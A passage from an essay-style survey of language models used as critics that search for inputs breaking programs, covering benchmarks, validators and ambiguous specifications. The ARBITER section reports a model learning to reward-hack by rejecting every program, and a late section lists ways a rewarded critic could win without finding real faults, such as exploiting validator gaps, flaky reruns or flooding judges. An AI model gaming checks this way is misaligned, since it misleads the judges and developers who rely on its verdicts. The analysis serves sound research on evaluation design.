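Language models did poorly in early experiments. For REFUTE, Sinha and colleagues selected 324 wrong submissions to Codeforces contests held between January 2024 and January 2025. They preferred programs that had passed all the official tests before somebody hacked them. They also had a model write a random input generator for each problem without seeing the submission, and dropped the 58 of 403 programs that this generator could break within a minute. Finally, they removed programs whose writers had planted failures on purpose.

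The table gives the percentage of programs that four of the five models broke.

| Model | Prompt only | Able to run code | Random search | Random search with the correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 15.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 7.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 9.9 |
| o3-mini (high) | 8.6 | 6.8 | 8.3 | Not given |

With only a prompt, R1 failed validation 45 times and V3 failed 36 times. Neither failed when it could run code, but running code may not be what helped, because in that setting the models also received the validator's error messages and could correct a rejected submission up to five times.

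Invalid inputs explain little of the low scores. With a prompt alone, R1 found counterexamples for about 19 of the 324 programs. If its 45 invalid inputs had been valid and had worked as often as the others, it would have found about three more. Most of its attempts apparently produced a valid input for which the incorrect program still gave the right output.

The models made another kind of error when they had to work out the correct output themselves. For the random search, each model wrote a generator of small inputs and a brute-force solution. A script ran this solution and the incorrect program on the generated inputs until their outputs differed, then submitted that input. On average, 35% of all samples ended with an input that was not a counterexample. Of these, 14% failed validation. The other 86%, or about 30% of all samples, came from a mistake in the model's brute-force solution,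 and the incorrect program gave the right output on those inputs.

o3-mini's search produced false counterexamples for 32% of the programs and real ones for only 8.3%. A judge who trusted its slow solution would have received almost four false counterexamples for every real one. Every program in REFUTE was wrong, so the judge would still have reached the right verdict by luck. Against a correct program, the same mistake would produce a wrong verdict, and no input validator could prevent it. The judge therefore needs a reference solution or checker that the critic didn't write.

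When the search used the correct solution instead, V3's success rate rose from 4.0% to 15.1%, the highest in the study. A fast, correct solution also let the search use large inputs, which the models' slow solutions could not process in time. Merely showing a model the correct solution helped much less: o3-mini's rate rose from 8.6% to 9.3%, and R1's fell from 5.8% to 4.6%.

### UOJ-Bench: attacking programs that passed every test

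Later models did much better on a different set of programs. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents UOJ-Bench, which is built from submissions to the Universal Online Judge. Users there can hack programs that have already passed all the tests. The site checks each hack much as Codeforces does. If the hack succeeds, the site adds the input to the problem's tests and reruns every full-score program.

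The benchmark's easier set has 479 programs that fail the standard tests. The harder set has 1,046 programs that passed those tests but failed on an input that a user later submitted to hack them. With one attempt per program, Gemini 3 Pro Preview found counterexamples for 61% of the easier set and 44% of the harder one. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, found them for 31% and 20%.

A critic can find bugs in programs for problems it can't solve itself. On the harder set, Gemini found counterexamples to 60% of programs for problems it could solve and 30% for problems it could not. The second figure is encouraging for oversight, where the critic may be less capable than whoever wrote the code.

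Repeated attempts helped a great deal. Xu and colleagues allowed Gemini up to 100 attempts on each program in a sample of 100 harder ones, and it broke 93. Giving GPT-OSS-120B the result of each failed attack worked hardly better than having it make the same number of independent attempts. Xu and colleagues estimate that checking the site's roughly 100,000 submissions a year this way would cost about $100,000, compared with less than $500 for the ordinary tests.

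Xu and colleagues also attacked 5,060 programs that had full scores on the site and no known fault. With repeated attempts, GPT-OSS-120B found new inputs on which more than 10% of them failed. The true share of faulty programs on the site is probably lower, because the team took more programs from problems with many past hacks.

The evidence for these new faults depends on the site's own tools. If an input breaks the reference solution, administrators investigate. If the reference passes and only a few programs fail, the site treats the failures as real bugs. This doesn't guarantee that the bugs are genuine, although Xu and colleagues say it does. If the search task's validator wrongly accepted [30, 20, 40], the reference would pass. Any accepted programs that searched like `leftmost` would fail, and if there were only a few of them, the site would record a bug in each. Repeated attempts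 give a model more chances to find such a gap, even by accident.

### How ARBITER learned to attack programs

Deng and colleagues trained ARBITER, a 35-billion-parameter model based on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, to search for inputs that make a program fail. ARBITER receives a problem statement and one program, which may be correct. It can run its own code and tests, but it never has access to the judge's official tests, reference solution, validator or checker.

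ARBITER finishes by submitting a verdict, an explanation and a Python script that prints one input. The verdict is either "Accepted" or a type of failure, such as a wrong answer or a timeout. ARBITER leaves the script empty if it accepts the program or predicts that it won't compile. Otherwise, the judge runs the script, validates the input, and tests the program against the reference solution on that input. ARBITER does not receive the result before it finishes, so it cannot correct a rejected input as the models in REFUTE could.

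During training, a correct "Accepted" verdict earns a reward of 1. When the program is faulty, the reward builds up in stages:

| Stage | Added reward |
|---|---|
| ARBITER gives a failure verdict | 0.05 |
| Its script runs | 0.05 |
| The input is legal | 0.10 |
| The program fails on the input | 0.75 |
| ARBITER names the right type of failure | 0.05 |

A legal input that doesn't break the program brings the total to 0.20. An illegal input earns at most 0.10 from the first two stages, whatever the program would have done with it. ARBITER earns an extra 0.10 if it breaks a program that had passed the official tests.

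The team first tried rewarding the model only for its verdict. Of the 20,000 training programs, 85% were faulty, so a model could earn a high reward by rejecting every program. Training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation problems stayed between 56% and 58%. The model's average tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to below one as it learned to guess the common answer instead of testing the programs.

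The staged reward fixes this for rejections, but accepting a program still requires no evidence. Suppose the model assigns probability $q$ to a program being faulty but cannot find an input that breaks it. The expected reward is $1 - q$ for accepting the program and $0.20q$ for rejecting it with a harmless legal input, assuming that attacks on correct programs earn nothing. Accepting therefore has the higher expected reward unless $q$ is above $1/1.2$, or about 83%. So ARBITER may accept a program even when it assigns a substantial probability to a bug that it could not demonstrate.

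Deng and colleagues tried a penalty of 0.5 for wrongly accepting a program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 78% to 81%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 77% to 63%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

Across UOJ-Bench and a new benchmark called USACO-Judge, the original model found counterexamples for 16% of faulty programs without tools and 41% with tools. After training, it found counterexamples for 63%. GPT-5.5 did so for 82% without tools.

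### Where the attacks fail

Deng and colleagues recorded how many attacks reached each stage. The table gives results for the harder set of UOJ-Bench. The first column is a percentage of all faulty programs, and each later column is a percentage of the attacks that reached the previous stage.

| Model | Submitted a script | Script ran | Input was legal | Program failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, no tools | 88.5 | 97.0 | 89.9 | 16.2 |
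| Qwen3.6-35B, with tools | 64.0 | 96.6 | 89.0 | 59.3 |
| ARBITER | 75.7 | 99.1 | 94.8 | 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, no tools | 83.1 | 89.3 | 90.0 | 30.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no tools | 75.3 | 100.0 | 99.1 | 89.9 |
| GPT-5.5, no tools | 89.1 | 99.4 | 98.9 | 88.0 |

Of every 100 faulty programs, ARBITER missed the bugs in about 24 and attacked the other 76, breaking about 50. About 21 of the unsuccessful attacks used a legal input that the program handled correctly, four used an illegal input, and one had a script that didn't run.

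Across all models and both benchmarks, 89% to 100% of the inputs were legal. The strongest models were near the top of that range. On the hard problems in USACO-Judge, all of Claude Opus 4.8's inputs and 99% of ARBITER's were legal.

These figures also help explain why the invalid inputs in REFUTE disappeared. Giving Qwen3.6 tools raised its chance of breaking a program with a legal input from 16% to 59%, but the share of legal inputs hardly changed. The tools let it see what the program did with an input, but not whether the task allowed that input. R1 and V3 therefore probably stopped failing validation mainly because they could read the validator's errors and try again. The comparison isn't exact, since Qwen3.6 attacked fewer programs when it had tools.

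All of these tasks have written limits, which the judge enforces with a validator. The USA Computing Olympiad publishes its problems, tests and solutions but not validators, so Deng and colleagues had experienced competitive programmers write one for each of the 39 problems in USACO-Judge. Validity this high is unlikely in ordinary software with unwritten limits, as the false crashes from OSS-Fuzz-Gen's harnesses showed.

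### Attacks on correct programs

The validity rates above come only from attacks on faulty programs, but invalid inputs do the most damage when the program is correct. No valid input can make a correct program fail, so if a critic appears to have broken one, either the input is invalid or the judge's expected output is wrong. A critic could therefore have a 99% validity rate against faulty programs even if all its apparent successes against correct programs were false.

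Models often reject the correct programs in USACO-Judge. On the hard problems, ARBITER accepted only 67% of them, Claude Opus 4.8 accepted 68% and GPT-5.5 accepted 80%. Deng and colleagues counted a program as faulty if any validated input broke it, so these figures exclude cases in which a model found a bug that the official tests had missed. Requiring a legal input on which the program fails would have prevented these wrong rejections, provided that the validator, reference solution and checker were right.

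The team also asked three competitive programmers to assess 400 of ARBITER's explanations. They judged 332 correct and 65 incorrect, and found the other three too vague to help. Of the 65 incorrect explanations, 37 described a bug in a program with full marks, and no validated input confirmed the bug. Another 21 described the runtime behaviour of a program that did not compile.

The number 37 depends on how the team defined an incorrect explanation. For a program with full marks, the assessors counted a claimed bug as real only if a validated input exposed it, so some of the 37 claims may describe real bugs that ARBITER failed to trigger. Among programs that compiled, ARBITER's inputs succeeded for 72% of the correct explanations that came with an input and 10% of the incorrect or vague ones. The same rule creates part of that gap, because a claim against a program with full marks needed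 a successful input to count as correct.

Deng and colleagues describe two full-score programs that ARBITER did break with legal inputs. The first solves *Hoof, Paper, Scissors Triples*, a problem about cows that play a game with fixed strategies. The program groups cows with the same strategy, then runs a loop whose length is the square of the group's size. ARBITER compared the program with a simpler one on 2,000 random cases and found no wrong answer. It then looked for slow code, found the loop, and gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy. This made the program attempt 40 billion steps and run out of time.

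The second program solves *Min Max Subarrays II*, which asks for an array that meets given limits on the smallest or largest value in certain ranges. The program uses 0 to mean that a position has no lower limit, but the task allows 0 as a limit, so the program cannot distinguish a limit of 0 from no limit. ARBITER produced a 14-byte input that requires a one-element array whose smallest value is 0. The array [0] is a solution, but the program printed −1, its answer for an impossible case.

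In the second case, the input is valid only if 0 is an allowed value. ARBITER checked the problem statement before submitting, and the judge's validator confirmed that 0 is allowed. If the statement had required positive limits, the program's use of 0 would have been a sensible shortcut, and the input would not have shown that the program was wrong.

A person could check the 14-byte input by hand. Most of ARBITER's legal inputs were smaller than a kilobyte, but 7% to 24%, depending on the benchmark, were at least a megabyte. A judge has to rely on a program to validate those.

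A breaking input is less useful for repairing a program than for judging it. Deng and colleagues gave ARBITER's feedback to two models that were revising their own solutions. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the models scored higher with the verdict and explanation than with the verdict and breaking input. Adding the input to the verdict and explanation did not consistently improve scores.

### Using inputs to choose between candidates

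ARBITER attacks one program at a time. Other methods compare several candidates and look for inputs on which their outputs differ. In S\* (2025), for example, a model writes inputs to distinguish two programs, then uses the programs' outputs to choose between them.

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *ExPairT-LLM*, organise the comparison as a tournament:

1. The system runs every candidate on a few starting inputs and puts programs with identical outputs in the same group.
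2. For each pair of groups, a model sees the inputs and both sets of outputs, and chooses the better set. The group with the most wins goes through.
3. The model then compares the first program in the winning group with each of the others. If it thinks that two are not equivalent, it proposes an input that should separate them.
4. The system runs both programs on that input. If the outputs differ, it divides the group using the new input and holds another tournament. When the model finds no further difference, the system returns the first program in the group.

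One example is a function that returns the length of a string. A program that counts letters and one that always returns 6 give the same answer on "Banana". The model then proposes the input "Apple", for which the first program returns 5 and the second returns 6. The model chooses 5 as the correct output.

The method worked well on common benchmarks. CodeLlama wrote 25 candidates for each HumanEval task. Excluding tasks on which all the candidates were right or all were wrong, ExPairT-LLM chose a correct one for 89% of tasks, compared with 67% for the best earlier method. Across five code-writing models, the success rate fell by an average of 7.7 points without the model's search for separating inputs, and by 24.6 points when the method automatically chose the largest group.

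Step 4 checks that an input separates two programs, but no step checks whether the task allows that input. Suppose the candidates for the search task are `leftmost`, which is correct, and `hasty`, which stops too early. Both return 1 when they search [10, 20, 30] for 20, so they start in the same group. If the model proposes searching the unsorted list [30, 20, 40] for 20, `hasty` returns 1 and `leftmost` returns 0. The system confirms that the outputs differ. The model then chooses 1 because 20 is at that position, and the system returns the faulty program. A legal input, such as [10, 20, 30] with 30 as the target, would have led to the right choice.

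Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen prove that their method always returns a correct program if the candidates include one and the model answers every question accurately. The example is consistent with this proof because the model must decide whether programs are equivalent *for the task*, and an accurate answer would not rely on an unsorted array. The proof therefore assumes that the model is right about validity, and the algorithm doesn't check for mistakes about it. The high success rates suggest that such mistakes seldom led to the wrong choice on these benchmarks. Running the judge's validator before step 4, where one exists, would remove the risk.

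ARBITER can also choose between candidates by reviewing each one separately. On pools of 64 programs for LiveCodeBench problems, choosing a program that ARBITER accepted gave a correct one 82.6% of the time. The published figure for Ma and colleagues' method, which runs the candidates on generated inputs, is 73.7%. The comparison is approximate because Deng and colleagues generated new pools and did not match the amount of computation. Their selection used ARBITER's verdicts alone, with no validator to check its inputs, so nothing filtered out its false rejections.

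### Counterexamples with a machine-checked proof

Mathematicians can avoid both kinds of false witness in REFUTE, the invalid input and the wrong expected output, by writing their counterexamples in Lean. Lean is a language for stating theorems and proofs, and its software checks every step. To show that a program $A$ is wrong in Lean, a critic has to prove

$$\exists x,\; P(x) \wedge \neg R(x, A(x)).$$

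The critic must prove both parts, that the input meets the precondition and that the output is wrong. Here is the earlier refutation of "every prime is odd", written in Lean:

```lean
example : ¬ ∀ n : ℕ, Nat.Prime n → n % 2 = 1 := by
  intro claim
  have bad : 2 % 2 = 1 := claim 2 Nat.prime_two
  exact absurd bad (by decide)
```

The second line assumes the claim. The third applies it to 2, so the critic has to supply `Nat.prime_two`, a proof from Lean's mathematics library that 2 is prime. This implies that 2 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 2, which the last line shows to be false. Lean would reject 4 in the third line because the critic could not supply a proof that 4 is prime.

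With a validator, the judge relies on a program that may omit a condition. In Lean, the critic must prove every condition in the statement, so it cannot skip one by accident. The second half of the formula also makes a reference solution unnecessary, because the critic proves directly that the output is wrong.

However, the critic has to do more work, and some valid witnesses become harder to submit. The task with a unique satisfying assignment, for example, would always require a proof of uniqueness. Somebody also has to write $P$, $R$ and the behaviour of the program in Lean, which few software projects have done.

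Lean checks the proof against the formal statement, and people can make mistakes when writing that statement. If someone translated the search task into Lean and forgot to require a sorted array, [30, 20, 40] would be a true counterexample to the formal claim that `leftmost` is correct, and Lean would accept the proof. Whether `leftmost` is at fault would still depend on what the task's author meant.

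## Ambiguous specifications: when both programs may be right

People usually state programming tasks in ordinary language. A sentence that seemed clear to its author can have two reasonable meanings for an input the author never thought about. Two programs may then disagree on that input because each follows a different meaning, and no validator or proof checker can help until someone chooses which meaning is intended.

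### Readings as a set of specifications

We can treat an ambiguous statement as a set of specifications $(P_1, R_1), \ldots, (P_k, R_k)$, one for each reasonable reading. In the search task, the unclear phrase is "the value's position". For the earlier search for 20 in [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], it has at least four readings:

| Reading | Is the input allowed? | `exact` returns 2 | `leftmost` returns 1 |
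|---|---|---|---|
| Any position that holds the value | Yes | Right | Right |
| The first such position | Yes | Wrong | Right |
| The last such position | Yes | Wrong | Wrong |
| The only such position, so the value cannot repeat | No | No verdict | No verdict |

An input $x$ condemns program $A$ only if $A$ is wrong under every reading:

$$\text{for every } i,\quad P_i(x) \wedge \neg R_i(x, A(x)).$$

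While all four readings are possible, this input doesn't show that either program is wrong. Suppose the task's author then says that values may repeat and that one particular copy is wanted, but doesn't say whether it is the first or the last. `exact` is wrong under both remaining readings, so we can reject it without knowing the right answer. We can't yet reject `leftmost`, because it is right under one of them.

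Several inputs together can prove more than any one of them. With the same two readings open, `exact` returns 1 when it searches [20, 20, 30] for 20, which is the last copy. It also returns 1 on [10, 20, 20], which is the first copy. Each output is right under one reading, but no single reading makes both right. A critic can therefore condemn a program with a set of inputs $W$ if

$$\text{for every } i \text{ there is an } x \in W \text{ with } P_i(x) \wedge \neg R_i(x, A(x)).$$

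When a specification is ambiguous, the judge should run the whole test suite once per reading and accept a program that passes at least one complete run. A checker that accepted each output if it was right under some reading would accept `exact` on both of the short arrays, although `exact` follows neither rule. An ordinary checker is enough for a task that openly allows several outputs, such as "Return any position that holds the value", because that is a single specification.

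All of this depends on which readings count as reasonable. When `hasty` searches [10, 20, 30] for 30 and returns −1, its author can't claim that −1 means the last element, as it does in Python, because the task includes the words "counting from 0". If authors could add readings freely after seeing a witness, they could excuse any output.

### Hidden tests that enforce one reading

SWE-bench is a benchmark built from real changes to open-source Python projects. A model receives the text of an issue (a bug report or feature request) and the code from before the developers resolved the issue, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs hidden tests that the developers wrote for their own fix. These tests can depend on choices that the issue doesn't mention.

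OpenAI recognised early on that many of the issues were underspecified, and in 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that had passed review by software engineers. Many flawed tasks got through. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%:

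- **Narrow tests (35.5%)** require implementation details that the issue doesn't specify. One issue asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails with an import error.
- **Wide tests (18.8%)** check functionality that the description leaves out. The developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, fixed three problems with one function in a single change. The task describes one of them, but the tests cover all three.
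- **Other flaws (5.1%)** did not fit either group.

"Ambiguous" arguably understates the problem with these tasks. No one could infer from the first issue that the name `get_annotation` is required, so the tests enforce a specification that doesn't match any reasonable reading of the issue.

A model can still pass such tests if it has seen the project's later code or documentation. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, a Django task, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1 and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it.

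The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because a model is more likely to keep failing tasks with unfair tests. About 82 flawed tasks would be 16% of the full 500 if all the unaudited tasks were sound. Epoch AI, a research organisation, had estimated that only 5% to 10% of tasks were invalid, and noted that the figure would be closer to 5% if assessors relied more on conventions known to experts on each project. Some of the gap may therefore come from how much each team expected a programmer to infer.

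OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. Agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final judgement, classing 200 as broken (27.4% of the benchmark). Engineers, working five to a task, classed 249 as broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

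The audit describes four kinds of flaw: tests that are too strict, prompts that omit requirements the tests enforce, prompts that mislead, and tests that cover too little. The last kind lets wrong programs pass, so the 30% is not the share of tasks that reject correct programs. The deeper reviews covered only the flagged tasks, so any flaws in the other 445 went uncounted. OpenAI has some interest in blaming the tests because these benchmarks score models it sells, but for SWE-bench Verified it published examples that anyone can check against the projects' public code.

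### What a difference between two patches proves

Whereas the SWE-bench audits examined the tests, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches that had passed them. Their tool, PatchDiff, looks for inputs that distinguish a model's patch from the developers' own. It finds functions that the patches affect and that the project's tests call directly. For these functions, it has a language model write tests that pass with one patch and fail with the other. To exclude unreliable tests, PatchDiff runs each one 20 times with each patch.

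Across three coding tools, 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the developers' patch on at least one generated test. The researchers examined 77 of these patches by hand.

| Verdict on the model's patch | Number |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 22 |
| Right, because the difference came from an unrelated change in the developers' patch | 2 |
| Right, because the test used an illegitimate input | 2 |
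| Undecidable from the issue and the project | 51 |

One of the wrong patches was for SymPy. Creating a point with automatic evaluation switched off raised an error about imaginary coordinates even when all the coordinates were real. The model's patch skipped the check in that mode. PatchDiff's test creates a point with an imaginary coordinate, which the developers' version correctly rejects and the model's accepts. The issue was about false alarms and gave no reason to drop the check, so the patch is wrong under any reasonable reading.

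In Matplotlib, a plotting library, saving a figure to a file crashed because its canvas attribute could not be saved. The model's patch leaves the canvas empty when the figure is loaded again, whereas the developers' patch keeps it available. The issue's only requirement was that the crash stop, so Wang and colleagues could not say whether an empty canvas was acceptable.

In this sample, an unclear specification was the obstacle 51 times and an invalid input only twice. PatchDiff's choice of functions may explain part of this difference, since the project's own tests show how to call them properly. The verdicts are also judgements, mostly made by one researcher who consulted a colleague on doubtful cases. Still, a validator would have helped this researcher little, because most of the doubt was about $R$ rather than $P$.

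Scores depend heavily on how undecidable cases are counted. If every patch that differs from the developers' version counts as a failure, the three tools' success rates fall by 17.3 percentage points on average. If only patches that are certainly wrong count as failures, Wang and colleagues estimate that the published rates are about six points too high.

### Database queries with a faulty reference

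The undecidable patches differed from a reference that was at least a plausible fix. In work on database queries, the reference itself is often wrong.

Text-to-SQL systems translate a question in English into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. The BIRD benchmark pairs each question with a reference query written by a person. Its official test runs the reference and the system's query on one database and compares the rows they return. In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) searched for other databases on which the two queries would differ. Their tool turns both queries into a logical formula, and a solver looks for a database, with at most five rows per table, on which the queries return different results. The tool then runs both queries on that database in ordinary database software to confirm the difference.

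The input here is a whole database, and its precondition is the set of constraints in the schema, which defines the tables. For example, values in a primary key column cannot repeat. The solver must satisfy the constraints it is given, so the databases it generates are valid by construction.

One BIRD question asks how many male patients who were tested between 1995 and 1997 and then diagnosed with Behçet's disease did not stay in hospital. One query counts examinations and the other counts patients, so they return different counts when a patient has two examinations. The schema allows this because a patient's number can appear many times in the examinations table. Klopfenstein and colleagues consider both queries defensible, since the question might be about the hospital's workload or about the number of people.

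Another question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query contains the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, which is meant to exclude both normal results, "-" and "+-". But SQL treats the text after `OR` as a separate condition that is false, so the query excludes only "-". A database with a single patient whose result is "+-" exposes the mistake, and a judge who trusted the reference would mark the correct query wrong.

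The search lowered the measured accuracy of ten text-to-SQL systems by 9.8 to 13.5 percentage points. But when the researchers examined 50 of the differences for one system, the system's query was the main problem in only 26%. The question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference was at fault in more than half. On 36 questions, all ten systems passed the official test but differed from the reference on some other database. The researchers found a faulty reference in 31 of these, an ambiguous question in three and an error by the systems in two. Systems can share mistakes, but when every candidate disagrees with the reference, the judge should examine the reference first.

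Deciding whether a reference is faulty or the question is ambiguous takes judgement, because calling the reference faulty means deciding that the question has only one reasonable reading. This may be one reason Klopfenstein and colleagues found much less ambiguity than Wang and colleagues did.

A database can also satisfy the schema but be one that would never occur in practice. Tremante, Klopfenstein and colleagues (2026), in *SpotIt+*, searched BIRD's example data for further constraints, such as columns that are never empty or the range of values in a column. They found 6,264 candidates, and a language model kept the 1,916 it classified as likely to hold beyond the examples. Adding these constraints removed some of the differences, which raised the systems' measured accuracy by two to four points.

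Such constraints can hide real errors. One question asks about districts where the average income is above 8,000 but no more than 9,000, and the reference wrongly includes 8,000. Incomes in the example data start at 8,110, so a constraint copied from the data would have ruled out 8,000, the only value that exposes the mistake. The language model widened the range instead.

Other choices look more arbitrary. In the example data, every chemical bond has a recorded type and every racing driver has a recorded nationality. The language model kept the rule about bonds and dropped the one about drivers, so the same kind of difference between two queries disappeared for bonds but remained for drivers. Tremante and colleagues leave the final choice of constraints to the user. Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) take a similar approach in *ParSEval*, with a tool that shows how the disagreements change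 when key constraints apply or when repeated rows count.

### Distinguishing inputs as questions

If two readings of a specification require different behaviour on an input, someone can show that input to the person who wanted the program and ask what should happen. The answer helps complete the specification, even though the input alone can't show which program is right.

The idea comes from program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs. In oracle-guided synthesis, which Susmit Jha and colleagues described in 2010, the system finds a program that fits all the examples. It then looks for a second program that also fits them and an input on which the two differ. It gets the right output for that input from an oracle, such as the user, and adds the answer to its examples. It repeats these steps until all programs that fit the examples behave the same way.

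Early systems found the separating inputs with solvers, which is not feasible for general programming languages. TiCoder, first described in *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), gets them from a language model instead. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, explain how it works:

1. A model writes several candidate programs and several tests, each with an input and an expected output.
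2. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate and picks the test that divides the candidates most evenly. If $G^+$ are the candidates that pass and $G^-$ those that fail, the test's score is the smaller group's size divided by the larger's.
3. The user says whether the expected output is right. The user can also answer "undefined" if the input breaks the precondition.
4. TiCoder removes the candidates that contradict the answer. After "undefined" it removes none.

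An even split is best because either answer from the user eliminates about half of the candidates. If eight candidates all behave differently, three such questions could be enough.

Fakhoury and colleagues give an example from MBPP, a benchmark of short Python functions. The function should return true if a string "contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore". The benchmark's hidden tests allow exactly two sequences, so a program that accepts "aa_bb_cc" fails. Fakhoury and colleagues call such a program subtly buggy, but it follows a fair reading of the task description. For their user study, they rewrote the description to say "two sequences" and "a single underscore", which rules out "aa_bb_cc".

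*Intent Formalization* (2026) gives an example similar to ours with repeated values. A user asks for the elements that two lists share, then rejects a test whose expected output keeps duplicates. This shows that the user wants each shared element only once, so TiCoder removes the programs that return duplicates.

A yes-or-no question can eliminate acceptable programs when more than one output is acceptable. Suppose TiCoder asks whether searching [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] for 20 should return 1. A user who would accept any copy says yes. TiCoder then removes every program that returns something else, including `exact`, which this user would also have accepted. It would be better to list positions 1, 2 and 3 and ask which are acceptable. The answers "only 1", "only 3", "all of them" and "this array should never occur" correspond to the four readings in the table, so one question would identify the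 reading the user intends.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 programmers, nine of them academics. In each of three tasks, participants had to pick the correct program from five, or say that none was correct. The success rate was 40% without questions and 84% with yes-or-no questions. When participants had to supply the output themselves, the rate was 64%, which was not a statistically significant improvement over 40%. The researchers chose tests they knew would expose at least one faulty program, which real use would not guarantee.

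One task in that study was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, starting from 0. Everyone who saw [1, 2, 4, 6] with the output 0 correctly approved it, but when the output was hidden, half of the participants wrongly answered 3. TiCoder takes the user's answers as the truth, so that answer would make it remove every correct program.

In a larger experiment, the answers came from reference solutions instead of users. Within five questions, the share of tasks for which the first program was correct rose by about 46 percentage points on average, across four models and two benchmarks. The gain would probably be smaller with real users, who can misread questions.

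ClarifyGPT (2023) checks whether sampled programs disagree and, if they do, has a model ask the user a question in words. SpecFix (2025) does not consult the user. It rewrites the task description so that the programs a model generates from it agree more often and fit the available examples. Without the user's answer, a rewrite can make every program agree on an interpretation the user did not intend.

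### Who may settle a reading

The obvious person to decide what an ambiguous specification means is whoever the program is for, such as the user, the project's maintainers or the contest's setter. The critic and the program's author should not decide, because each benefits from a particular answer. Some apparent ambiguities need no decision, because a project's conventions often show what an issue means. For this reason, the investigating agents in the SWE-bench Pro audit could examine the surrounding code.

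One objection is that a decision made after the programs exist favours one side. If the task's author already had the first copy in mind, the decision only records that intention, so it doesn't matter that `leftmost` benefits. But if the author never thought about repeated values, the decision creates a new rule, and anyone who makes it knowing that `leftmost` returns 1 and `exact` returns 2 is choosing which program counts as correct.

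Hiding which program produced which output stops people from deliberately favouring one program, but the outputs they see can still influence their answers. The participants who approved 0 had seen it on the screen, and half of those who had not seen it gave a different answer. Fakhoury and colleagues warn that people might also approve a wrong output if a test showed them one. Listing every plausible output, including ones that neither program produced, should reduce this effect.

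A better remedy is to resolve ambiguities before the contest begins. The task's author can have a model write several throwaway programs from the draft statement, look for inputs on which they produce different outputs, and clarify the statement to settle what the correct outputs are. No competing program exists yet, so the clarifications can't favour one. This will miss any ambiguity that all the throwaway programs resolve in the same way.

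If an ambiguity appears later, the fairest rule is to clarify the statement for future programs and give no verdict on the current ones from that input. Where specifications are vague, this rule leaves many differences undecided. It would give no verdict on about two thirds of those that Wang and colleagues examined. A critic who has found a real fault can often avoid the problem by choosing another input. For example, `hasty` fails on [10, 20, 30], where no value repeats, so its output is wrong under all four readings.

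## Critics rewarded for winning: abuse of invalid inputs and the safeguards

A critic who earns a reward whenever a program fails may have good reason to look for inputs of doubtful validity, which a critic looking for a real fault has good reason to avoid.

Suppose the judge pays the critic for each input that the validator accepts and on which the checker rejects the program's output. Let $V$ be the set of inputs the validator accepts, and let $C(x, y)$ mean that the checker accepts output $y$ for input $x$. The critic wins against program $A$ when

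$$x \in V \;\wedge\; \neg C(x, A(x)).$$

But the program is wrong on $x$ only when

$$P(x) \wedge \neg R(x, A(x)).$$

If the program is faulty, one input can meet both conditions. If the program is correct, no input meets the second, so the critic can win only through a mistake by the judge or the judge's tools. Training makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a critic that happens to get an invalid input past the validator will tend to submit more like it, even without planning to.

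### Ways to win without finding a fault

The simplest abuse exploits a gap in the validator. Without an order check, for example, the validator accepts [30, 20, 40], which makes `leftmost` fail. Similar arrays will break other correct programs that rely on the order. The oversized hacks in Codeforces Round 938 got through a similar gap, although the hackers may simply have overlooked the limit.

Some promises are too hard for any validator to check, such as the promise that a formula has exactly one satisfying assignment. A critic can choose two assignments and then write only clauses that both satisfy. The critic then knows the promise is false, but with 100 variables the program's defender may never find a second assignment to prove it.

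A critic can also submit the same input repeatedly to exploit behaviour that varies between runs. Suppose a correct program normally finishes just within the time limit but misses it in 1% of runs because the machine is busy. In 300 runs, the chance of at least one timeout is about 95%.

When the meaning of a task is contested, a critic can attack both sides of a disagreement. When `exact` returns 2 on [10, 20, 20, 20, 30], the critic can claim that the task wants the first copy of 20. When `leftmost` returns 1, the critic can claim that it wants the last. A judge who hears the two claims separately may accept both.

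A critic can also submit more claims than the judge can examine. Suppose 200 claims arrive in a day, 10 of them concern real faults, and the judge has time for 20. If the judge picks claims at random, they will examine only one real fault on average. Accepting the other 180 claims unread would harm correct programs, and rejecting them unread would miss the other nine real faults.

A program's author has the opposite incentive, to call every damaging input out of scope. After `hasty` fails on [10, 20, 30], its author might say that real arrays have hundreds of elements. If the judge accepts this, the author can excuse the next failure the same way, because every input has some feature that the specification doesn't mention. Meyer's rule against hidden clauses prevents this when the precondition is written down. When the precondition is unwritten, the judge may not be able to tell an excuse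 from a fair objection, such as the `requests` maintainer's reply that `LookupDict` was never meant to behave like a dictionary.

The best documented of these abuses is the flood of reports that curl's rewards attracted, which led the project to end the rewards. Validators and specifications also have gaps, but the claim that critics will look for them is inferred mainly from critics' incentives.

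### Why a low average error rate is not enough

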